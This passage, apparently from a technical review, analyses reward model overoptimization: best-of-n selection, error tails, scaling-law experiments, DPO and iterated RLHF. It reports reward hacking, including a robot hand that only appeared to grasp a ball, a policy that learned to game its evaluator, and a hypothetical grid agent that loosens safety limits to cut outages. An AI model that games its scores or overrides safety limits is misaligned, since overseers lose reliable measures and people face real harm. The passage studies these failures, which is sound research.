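Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts, but the Llama model would almost never write it. Using it 1% of the time would move the output distribution 13 nats away from the Llama model's and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

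This is reasonable evidence against the extreme version of the problem in these two models, but weaker evidence that best-of-n is safe. The researchers measured the distribution of scores rather than errors, and 16,000 samples would probably miss a badly overrated output that occurs once in 100,000. A reward model with light-tailed errors can also still cause overoptimization if the errors depend on quality.

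Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed, independent errors cannot cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimization with reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, perhaps because features that earn undeserved points also make an answer worse. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier work differed from the open ones.

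### When error depends on quality

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that quality and error are independent in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the two are jointly normal, m(u) is still a straight line, with slope (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U). The slope is always positive when quality varies more than error. It can be negative when error varies more than quality and tends to be higher for worse outputs. For example, variances of 1 for quality and 4 for error, with a covariance of −1.5, give a slope of −0.25, so best-of-2 is already worse on average than a single draw. Because m(u) is a straight line, average quality in a jointly normal model cannot rise and then fall as n increases.

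They also show that the correlation between score and quality approaches zero among increasingly high-scoring outputs, even when selection keeps improving quality. With a reliability of 0.5, the correlation is 0.71 across all outputs but only 0.30 among the top 1%. A developer who finds that the score barely ranks the best outputs therefore can't conclude from this alone that overoptimization has occurred.

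Outside the jointly normal case, dependence between quality and error can do harm even if the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the evaluator is perfect except on outputs with quality between −1 and 1, where it makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4. An output that scores 2 has an expected quality of about 0.87, but one that scores 3 has an expected quality of only about 0.45. Outputs with a quality of 3 are so rare that a score of 3 more likely comes from a mediocre output with a large positive error. At higher scores, expected quality never exceeds about 1.

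Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example combines dependence with heavy tails. True quality has a minimum of zero and an average of 1, and the worst outputs tend to have the largest errors. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs above it falls towards zero. In this example, a lighter error tail makes that average lower. If the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x², the average quality of outputs that score above 100 is about 0.0001. If it falls as 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001, because an error of 100 is then even stronger evidence of a bad output.

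In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had earlier distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure too hard is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They traced the difference to the tail of the error. The later example shows that the tail alone is not enough to predict the damage, because the dependence between error and quality also matters.

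### Why a low average error gives little protection

Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs, which developers can measure. Best-of-n reweights an output at percentile p by a factor of n × pⁿ⁻¹, and the square of this factor averages n²/(2n − 1) under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the winner's mean absolute error is at most e × n/√(2n − 1), or roughly e × √(n/2) for large n.

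An evaluator can come close to this limit. Suppose it scores every output correctly except for a fraction 1/n, which it overrates by e√n and ranks at the top. Its root-mean-square error is e. About 63% of batches of n outputs contain at least one overrated output, so the winner's mean error is about 0.63 × √n × e.

The evaluator in the worked example has e = 0.22. At n = 1,000, the winner's mean error can be at most 4.95, and it is actually 4.43. If the same e came from independent Gaussian noise, the mean error would be only about 0.16. A developer who knows only e cannot tell whether to expect a mean error near 4.43 or near 0.16.

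*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses an inequality of the same form to bound how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy in true quality. The bound has two parts. The first, roughly C/n, accounts for the risk of not drawing a good enough output. C is the *coverage* coefficient, which measures how rarely the base policy writes what the better policy writes. If the better policy produces only the base policy's best 1% of answers, C is 100. The second part, √n × e, accounts for the risk of choosing an output that the evaluator overrates.

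The two parts balance when n is about (C/e)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall of about (C × e²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot improve on this dependence on e in the worst case, but that a pessimistic selection method can reduce the shortfall to √(C × e²). If we ignore constants and logarithms, then on a quality scale from 0 to 1 with C = 100 and e = 0.01, best-of-n would do best with about 460 candidates and fall short by 0.22, while the pessimistic method would fall short by 0.10.

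These are worst-case results for problems constructed so that the evaluator's errors do the most harm. But the same pattern appeared in an experiment on school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose and then fell as n increased.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (who also worked on the earlier analysis) dispute that best-of-n is inferior. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which output is selected, so squared error is an odd way to judge an evaluator used only for ranking. They instead measure how often the evaluator prefers the worse of two outputs from the base policy, and judge selection by win rate. By these measures, best-of-n with the right n is as good as any method. They also observe that well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the more complicated method in the earlier paper's experiments.

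They agree, however, that too large an n makes the chosen output worse. The evaluator in the worked example chooses the wrong output in only 0.2% of random pairs, but the output it picks from 1,000 candidates beats a fresh output only 38% of the time. The best n also depends on the measure. Win rate peaks at about 94% with around 30 candidates, while average quality peaks with around 80 candidates. Finding either peak requires some access to true quality, and Huang and colleagues warn that the right n may be impossible to know for an individual prompt.

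### Pass/fail evaluators

Many evaluators only accept or reject, such as tests that a program passes or fails. m(u) then has two values, the share of accepted outputs that are correct and the share of rejected outputs that are correct. If the first share is higher, drawing more candidates for a prompt never lowers accuracy. As n grows, accuracy rises toward the first share but never exceeds it.

This ceiling depends on the model as well as the tests. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If a model writes correct programs 60% of the time, its ceiling is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.04), or 94%. With the same tests, a model that is right 10% of the time has a ceiling of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.09), or 53%. However many programs it samples, the weaker model therefore can't reach the 60% accuracy that the stronger model gets from a single attempt.

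Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the evaluator and much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the gold evaluator. For each HumanEval task, they drew at least 200 programs from each model. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. The researchers suspect that weaker models write more fragile code, but the arithmetic above would produce some of this pattern even if the tests caught the same share of every model's mistakes.

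More attempts can also reduce the value of a system that returns nothing when no program passes. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to returning a correct program, 0 to returning nothing, and a penalty of up to 8 to returning a wrong program. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even with free computation, and sometimes it was zero. With a penalty of c, returning a passing program is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for a penalty of 4. Easy tasks produce passing programs early, so later attempts mostly add passing programs for hard tasks, where a larger share of them are wrong.

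The models are from 2024 and people wrote the tests, so the numbers may not apply to current systems or to tests that a language model writes. The ceiling itself applies to any evaluator that accepts some wrong outputs. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof has a ceiling of 100%. Sriraman and Block note that the earlier analysis had already found best-of-n optimal for answers that are either right or wrong, when n is well chosen.

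### Searching beyond the base policy's likely outputs

Best-of-n rarely produces outputs that the base policy almost never writes. An agent that plans its actions to get the highest possible score can move much further from the base policy's usual behavior. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that such an agent, if capable enough, will tend to do worse than one that knows nothing.

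They compare an agent that acts without any knowledge of its surroundings or its designer's wishes with one that skilfully pursues an unrelated goal. The first is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with random settings that falls over. The second may do enormous damage, and a capable agent with a flawed score could end up behaving much like it. In one of their examples, an agent manages the software for a power grid and is scored partly on the number of outages. It could cut outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which would risk a major blackout.

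Their main theorem shows that the score must carry at least D/a bits of information about the designer's preferences to avoid this. Here a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and the performance of an agent with an unrelated goal. If acceptable performance is 0.5, the unrelated-goal baseline is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A human's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so training the score would take at least about 2.3 million comparisons.

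The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, which rules out the generalization that makes reward models useful. A second version lets the evaluator generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum could still be enormous, because an agent that cannot reach one outcome in a group may also be unable to reach the others. Their argument depends on how real outcomes are grouped, which they do not measure.

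They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even if a score can carry only a little information, there is some score and some limited amount of optimization pressure that together do better than acting without knowledge. The peak at 80 candidates in the worked example is consistent with this result, but the theorem only guarantees that a suitable score exists, not that the score a developer already has will help.

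### Selection and gaming

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide the ways a measure can fail under optimization into four kinds:

- **Regressional:** selecting for the measure also selects for its noise, as in the Gaussian model.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The worked example is extremal, since V = U for ordinary outputs but V = U − 7 for the fooling ones.
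- **Causal:** someone changes the measure without changing the goal in the same way, as when a teacher alters test scores.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with different goals, exploits the fact that people are using the measure.

The kinds can overlap. Independent heavy-tailed error is regressional in its mechanism, because selection picks up noise, but it makes the highest scores uninformative, much as an extremal failure does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Bayesian reasoning can correct for regressional error, but extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, questions whether the regressional kind belongs under Goodhart's law and notes that the adversarial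 kind is defined by agents, while the others are defined statistically.

When best-of-n selects from a language model's fixed base policy, which has no information about the evaluator, only the regressional and extremal kinds can occur. The policy already produces the fooling outputs at a rate of one in 1,000, and a larger n only makes them more likely to appear among the candidates. The average quality at each score, m(u), doesn't change.

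A learner that games the evaluator can change m(u). Suppose the model in the worked example learned which outputs fool the evaluator and produced them one time in 10 instead of one time in 1,000. With 10 candidates, the winner's expected quality would drop from 1.50 to −0.77, so a number of candidates that used to be safe would now make the chosen output worse. Developers can check for such a change by having people judge outputs from before and after training that received the same score. A drop in quality would show that m(u) had changed, but not that the model intended to deceive anyone.

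## What have experiments on reward models measured?

Theory alone is not enough to determine whether real reward models rank bad outputs near the top often enough to cause overoptimization. Experiments must also measure true quality at many levels of optimization pressure, and collecting enough human judgements to do this is expensive. For example, if the winner of best-of-n beats a reference answer 60% of the time at one value of n and 57% at a larger one, detecting that drop reliably takes about 4,200 comparisons at each value.

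In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human ratings by using a large reward model's scores instead. Their models are small and old by current standards, but later experiments still use this design.

### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, or gold evaluator, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3. The experiment treated its score as the true quality V and had four steps:

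1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold evaluator labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer to which it gave the higher score.
3. The researchers trained smaller evaluators on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. These learned evaluators had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
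4. They optimized the language model against each learned evaluator, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold evaluator.

Results for a single prompt are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a learned evaluator with 12 million parameters chose the correct answer, "A sponge", from 10 candidates. From 100 candidates, it chose an answer about tornadoes. The learned evaluator's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 candidates, it chose an answer about potholes, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. But the average gold score over many prompts followed a smooth curve that rose and then fell.

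### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score was approximately d(a − bd) for best-of-n and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. The constants differ between the two methods and between learned evaluators.

In the Gaussian model, the quality gain from best-of-n is close to a straight line in d, because k(n) is about 1.3d for the values of n tabulated earlier. That model therefore predicts b = 0, and a positive b measures how far the curve bends below the line. Elementary calculus gives the peaks:

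| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(a − bd) | d(a − b log d) |
| Value of d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

With made-up constants a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 standard deviation of the gold score when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 candidates. The gain falls back to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million candidates.

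The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new data followed the curve. The reinforcement learning curve has weaker support, because the researchers chose it after trying several alternatives and it cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the learned evaluator's own score, which rose almost linearly with d.

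Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against the learned evaluator's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### What the constants might mean

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants, a and b, using the kinds of Goodhart failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. The learned evaluator's score rises with slope s, and the gold score starts with a lower slope, a. They attribute s − a to regressional error, or noise. They attribute b mostly to extremal error, which arises as optimization reaches answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data.

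The interpretation of b is plausible, since independent Gaussian noise cannot make quality fall. But heavy-tailed errors, or errors that are larger for bad answers, could also cause the fall, and the experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

The scale of the scores also makes a hard to interpret. With raw scores in the Gaussian model, a/s would equal the reliability ρ. But the researchers rescaled each learned evaluator's scores to match the gold evaluator's degree of preference on ordinary pairs. In the Gaussian model, this kind of rescaling roughly multiplies the scores by ρ, which would remove most of the difference in slope. The size of the measured difference therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

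### Larger evaluators and more data

Larger learned evaluators did better under optimization. For best-of-n, both constants, *a* and *b*, changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted all the evaluators, and *b* fell as they grew. If *b* reflects the effect of unfamiliar answers, larger evaluators generalized to those answers better.

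More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although the constants did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, evaluators of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score over a single pass, whereas one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave much better results.

The researchers suspected that two evaluators with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data. They found only weak support for this. Even if it is true of evaluators trained the same way, a developer couldn't assume that it is true of evaluators trained differently.

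### Does a larger language model overoptimize more?

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same 12-million-parameter evaluator, and repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter evaluator. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the learned and gold scores was almost the same size. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the evaluator's errors faster.

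For best-of-n, the Gaussian model offers a simple explanation. If a larger model's answers are all better by the same amount, the inflation doesn't change. Reinforcement learning could behave differently, because a larger model might learn more quickly which features earn undeserved points. But in this experiment, the larger policy stayed closer to its starting point over the same number of training steps.

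The researchers acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a general rule, but a later test with three larger sizes is consistent with their result. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts, with a weak language model checking answers against lists of criteria. A panel of reference judges rated the larger models higher. But the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak checker newly credited during training, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three models.

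### The effect of a KL penalty

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty on KL divergence raised the learned evaluator's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the gap between the two scores widened. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early would.

Early stopping can still help by keeping the model from passing the peak, but only if someone knows where the peak is. The penalty did not raise the peak, though the researchers warn that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings. They set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. Their algorithm also limits how far the model moves in each update, and this separate limit stayed in place throughout.

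### Retraining the evaluator

Another remedy is to collect new preferences on the improved model's answers, train a new evaluator and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict how much this would help. Suppose the total distance d is divided equally among k rounds, with a fresh evaluator in each. One round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). Adding up k such rounds gives

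d(a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining therefore adds b × d × log k to the gain at a given distance. It does not change the a term, so it would not remove ordinary regressional error.

Under the formula, k rounds multiply both the best distance and the gain at the peak by k, so four rounds would give four times the gain of one. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up from round to round. The researchers stated both assumptions and expected the formula to fail for large enough k.

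*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator, learned evaluators of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimization shrank with each round but did not disappear, and for most methods the improvements tailed off after three rounds. With a single round, the gold score fell below its starting level beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences, provided each round restarted from the original policy.

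Training each new evaluator on the preferences from all rounds so far gave the best results. Some of that benefit came from having more data. But evaluators trained on only the latest round's preferences also did much better than the first evaluator, so fresh answers helped even without a larger dataset.

Gao and colleagues' assumption about distance corresponds to continuing each round from the last policy, which was the least successful choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. A policy that had already overoptimized could not recover, and its average gold score did not rise above the starting level in the third or fourth round. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable, but it prevented the accumulation of distance that the formula relies on.

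### Training without a separate reward model

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model. DPO trains the language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. This gives each answer y an *implicit* score, λ × log(p(y)/q(y)), where p is the trained model's distribution, q is the base policy's, and λ sets how strongly training discourages changes from the base policy.

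Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, showed that direct alignment algorithms can overoptimize too. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of λ. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate generally rose and then fell. When λ allowed large changes, the best results often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

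Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The experiments therefore support a rise followed by a fall in win rate, but give little reason to prefer either of their formulas over the other.

Here the smallest model overoptimized most, almost from the start, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under one of the three methods. This is consistent with the earlier result on policy size because in DPO the language model also supplies the implicit score, so a larger model is both a larger policy and a larger evaluator.

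Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to answers missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains two conflicting preferences, one for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the probabilities of A and B change by the same factor. A model can therefore minimize the loss by giving A and B half the probability each, or by giving nearly all of it to C, which nobody has judged.

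### How much gain the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data, but Aouad and colleagues propose one in a September 2026 paper. They say that with M comparisons and K nats of divergence, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly like √min(log M, K). K limits the gain when there is little optimization, and the amount of data limits it after that.

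They prove that no method can exceed a ceiling of this form, and that a suitable procedure can come close to it. The procedure compares every pair among about √(2M) answers to rank them completely. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 answers. For each prompt, it then picks the highest-ranked of the relevant answers, or of a random subset of them if K is small. For large M and K, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

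This guarantee applies only when p × √(2M) is at least 4. With p = 0.001, fewer than one of the 774 ranked answers would be relevant to a typical prompt, and M would have to reach 8 million for the guarantee to apply. The ceiling holds for any M, but it may be far above what is achievable on a given dataset.

Aouad and colleagues advise developers to increase K in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so this means making n proportional to the number of comparisons. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so developers can use the rule only as a guide to changing an n that already works. For example, if the best n is 50 with 10,000 comparisons, it should be about 500 with 100,000.

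For their experiments, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator and trained evaluators of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences in 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a 4-billion-parameter language model. For each learned evaluator, they found the n that gave the highest average gold score and checked how this peak gain depended on M.

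### Do the results support the law?

The experiments show that returns to data diminish quickly. For the smallest evaluator with noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Results were similar for larger evaluators, and when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

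The evidence for the square root is much weaker. For the smallest evaluator, a curve based on log M had an R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √(log M), and the difference was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fitted very slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951, but again the difference was not significant. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger evaluators when the labels were noise-free.

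Log M and √(log M) are hard to tell apart because, as the number of comparisons M rises from 600 to 300,000, ln M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range its square root is almost a straight line. If peak gains followed √(log M) exactly, a linear fit to log M would still have an R² of about 0.998. The choice of formula also makes little practical difference at this scale. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add 30% of the gain seen over the whole tested range under √(log M), and 37% under log M.

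The advice on how far to optimize has less support than the formula for gains, because the reported fits concern the height of the peak, not the value of n where it occurs. A direct test would measure whether the best n grows in proportion to M. The researchers also located each peak using gold scores, which a developer working with human preferences would not have for every candidate.

The theory also does not explain why optimizing too far does harm. In its proof that the ceiling is nearly achievable, each answer's score is its *posterior mean*, the true quality one should expect given all the comparisons. Like the cautious evaluator described earlier, such scores cause no optimizer's curse, so the selected answer's expected quality equals its expected score. Allowing more divergence never removes policies from the choice, so the best expected score cannot fall. Extra optimization past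 the ceiling would therefore be wasted but harmless. The fall in true quality in real experiments must come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal.

The theory also leaves out generalization to new answers, whereas in the experiments the gain from more data came from generalization, because both the prompts and the sampled responses were new. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered 1,000. The results may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might see a different curve.

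The theory also assumes that quality is normally distributed, but gold scores for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined in detail had a longer tail on the low side. The formula is best treated as a good description of these experiments. They only imitated reinforcement learning, by reweighting the 8,192 responses to each prompt, and Aouad and colleagues say the formula still needs testing with human preferences and with policies that are actually trained.

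### What a gold evaluator cannot show about human judgement

A gold evaluator also makes errors. Let its score be G = V + E, where V is now quality by human standards and E is the gold evaluator's error. The experiment measures a learned evaluator's error as U − G, which equals X − E, so any error the two evaluators share cancels out. If both overrate long answers by one point, the experiment does not detect this error, even though it causes selection to favor long answers.

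Two evaluators are likely to share errors when one learns from the other's labels, and more so when they have similar architecture and training, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for the gold and learned evaluators, which may reduce shared errors. If the gold evaluator alone underrates unusual but good answers, its score could fall while true quality is still rising. The measured peak could therefore come before or after the peak in true quality.

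The riddle shows that such errors occur. The gold evaluator gave 0.55 to the answer about potholes, which best-of-30,000 selected, and 0.48 to "A sponge", which best-of-10 selected. The pothole answer is therefore better by the experiment's definition of quality, though a person who knew the riddle would prefer "A sponge".

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes as the measure of preference. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They point out that people wrote these stories, so the figure does not show that people would agree with the gold evaluator about stories from a model trained against another evaluator. When they repeated part of their analysis with a different learned judge as the reference, the results were inconclusive overall.

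Having people judge the outputs removes the gold evaluator's errors but not all the uncertainty. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to compare summaries and closely monitored the quality of their judgements. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. People preferred the largest trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for length. Some of the preference for longer summaries may have been justified, since they can cover more of the original post. A gold evaluator trained on such judgements would learn the preference whether or not it was justified.

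Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the difference between human labels and what people actually want. In an earlier project they cite, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and the people watching approved. A gold evaluator trained on their approval would give the hand a high score, and that score would count as true quality in the experiment.

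## What changes when selection is repeated, as in reinforcement learning?

Each round of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the earlier rounds produced, so even mild selection becomes strong.

Suppose a developer trains a model to reproduce the winners of best-of-4 exactly, then runs best-of-4 again on the new model's answers. The second winner is the best of four answers that were each the best of four, so it has the same distribution as the best of 16 answers from the original model. Ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-4¹⁰, which selects from about a million candidates and has a KL divergence of 12.9 nats from the original model, although the developer never compares more than four answers at once.

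### The ideal policy

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for the policy that maximizes expected score minus a KL penalty. The formula multiplies the base policy's probability of each output by e^(bU), where U is the output's score and b is one divided by the penalty's weight, then rescales the results to sum to one. This b is unrelated to the constant b in Gao and colleagues' curves.

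Repeated selection leads to the same formula. If each round multiplies an output's probability by e^(ηU), where η is a small step size, then k rounds multiply it by e^(kηU), so b = kη.

Like averaging repeated scores, repeated selection reduces only the random part of the evaluator's error, while the fixed part pushes the same way in every round. (A real model seldom writes the same long answer twice, but the random part also averages out across answers that share a feature.)

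### How fast the error grows

Take any property f of an output. Its average under the ideal policy is E_b[f] = E[f e^(bU)] / E[e^(bU)], where the averages on the right are under the base policy. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

d E_b[f] / db = E_b[fU] − E_b[f] × E_b[U] = Cov_b(f, U).

Since U = V + X, this gives three rates of growth:

- mean error X grows at the rate Cov_b(X, U) = Var_b(X) + Cov_b(V, X)
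- mean quality V grows at the rate Cov_b(V, U) = Var_b(V) + Cov_b(V, X)
- mean score U grows at the rate Var_b(U), which is never negative.

The subscript means that the covariance is taken over the current policy's outputs, not the base policy's. In the Gaussian model, these covariances stay constant, so mean error is b × Var(X), mean quality is b × Var(V), and error makes up the same share of the gain as in best-of-n. In other cases, the covariances can change greatly during training.

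Suppose all outputs are equally good and the evaluator gives them all the same score, except for one type that it mistakenly scores 2 points higher. The base policy produces that type with probability 0.001.

| b | Probability of the overrated type | Mean error | Growth rate of mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
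| 4 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.91 | 0.17 |

The type's odds start at 0.001/0.999 and grow by a factor of e², or 7.4, for each unit of b. Its share is still only 5% at b = 2, because the type is too rare to contribute much covariance, but rises to 75% by b = 4. Best-of-n would need about 340 candidates to return this type 29% of the time, and about 1,400 to return it 75% of the time. Growth slows again as the share nears 100%, because nearly every output then has the same error and the evaluator has little left to select on.

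The ideal policy can also do more damage than best-of-n with the same evaluator. The evaluator in the earlier example is perfect except on one output in 1,000, which scores 5 but has a quality of −2. Under best-of-n, average quality peaked at about 2.1, with 80 candidates. Under the ideal policy, it peaks at only 0.75, near b = 1, and falls to −1.0 by b = 2. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, whereas the ideal policy weights each output by e^(bU), so a fooling output becomes more likely the larger its lead. The covariance between quality and score in this example starts at 0.99 and reaches zero near b = 1, so a developer who measured it only on the base policy would have no warning of the decline.

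Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that average quality changes direction at most once as b grows, for any bounded true quality. This isn't true in general. Suppose four types of output score 0, 1, 2 and 3, have true qualities of 0, 1, −1 and 2, and are produced by the base policy in the proportions 1 : e⁻² : e⁻⁸ : e⁻¹⁸. Average quality is then 0.12 at b = 0, 0.68 at b = 4, −0.47 at b = 8 and 1.64 at b = 12, so it changes direction at least twice. The theorem does hold if the average quality at each score, m(u), changes direction only once. Otherwise, a developer who sees quality fall can't be sure that it will keep falling.

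### Reweighting and training

The ideal policy only reweights outputs the base policy already produces. Sampling from it directly is impractical because each word would require a sum over every possible continuation. Khalaf and colleagues found that best-of-n with a random n, equal to one plus a Poisson draw, is a close substitute that needs no training. If the scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal policy's at the same expected score.

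For all these methods, outputs with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so m(u) does not change. Real training adjusts weights that the model uses for every prompt, so an update that makes a feature more common in answers to one question can make it more common in answers to others. This can happen even when the feature scored well only because of an evaluator error.

For example, suppose that opening with praise for the question adds 2 points to the score on personal questions. On technical questions, it adds nothing to the score and lowers true quality by 1 point. The base policy opens one in 1,000 answers this way on both kinds of question. At b = 3, the ideal policy would do so in 29% of answers to personal questions but still only one in 1,000 answers to technical ones. If a trained model also opened 29% of its technical answers with praise, average quality on technical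 questions would fall by 0.29 at every score. Reweighting could not cause this fall, and it would not show up in the scores.

Generalization also spreads good habits, which is why training works at all. Training can also miss errors that the ideal policy would amplify. An output type with a 2-point advantage and a starting probability of one in a billion would make up half of the ideal policy's outputs at b = 10.4. A run that drew a million answers would probably never sample it, unless training first made similar answers more common.

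*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a related failure in a simulated traffic task. A policy trained on a flawed score learned to make cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. The score tracked the true goal well for ordinary driving but not for this behaviour. Training can therefore reach outputs that are very rare under the base policy. The example does not test whether an error learned in one situation spreads to others, and reweighting alone can also make rare outputs common.

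### The same bias in value learning

Researchers encountered a version of this problem in reinforcement learning long before language models. In Q-learning, the method behind the earlier demonstration with ten actions, a program updates its estimate of an action's value after taking that action. It moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimated value among the actions available next. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

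Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that taking this maximum turns zero-mean errors into a systematic overestimate. If n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the highest error averages ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). With five actions and ε = 0.1, that is 0.067. The bias is zero if one action is so much better than the rest that the errors can't change which action ranks highest.

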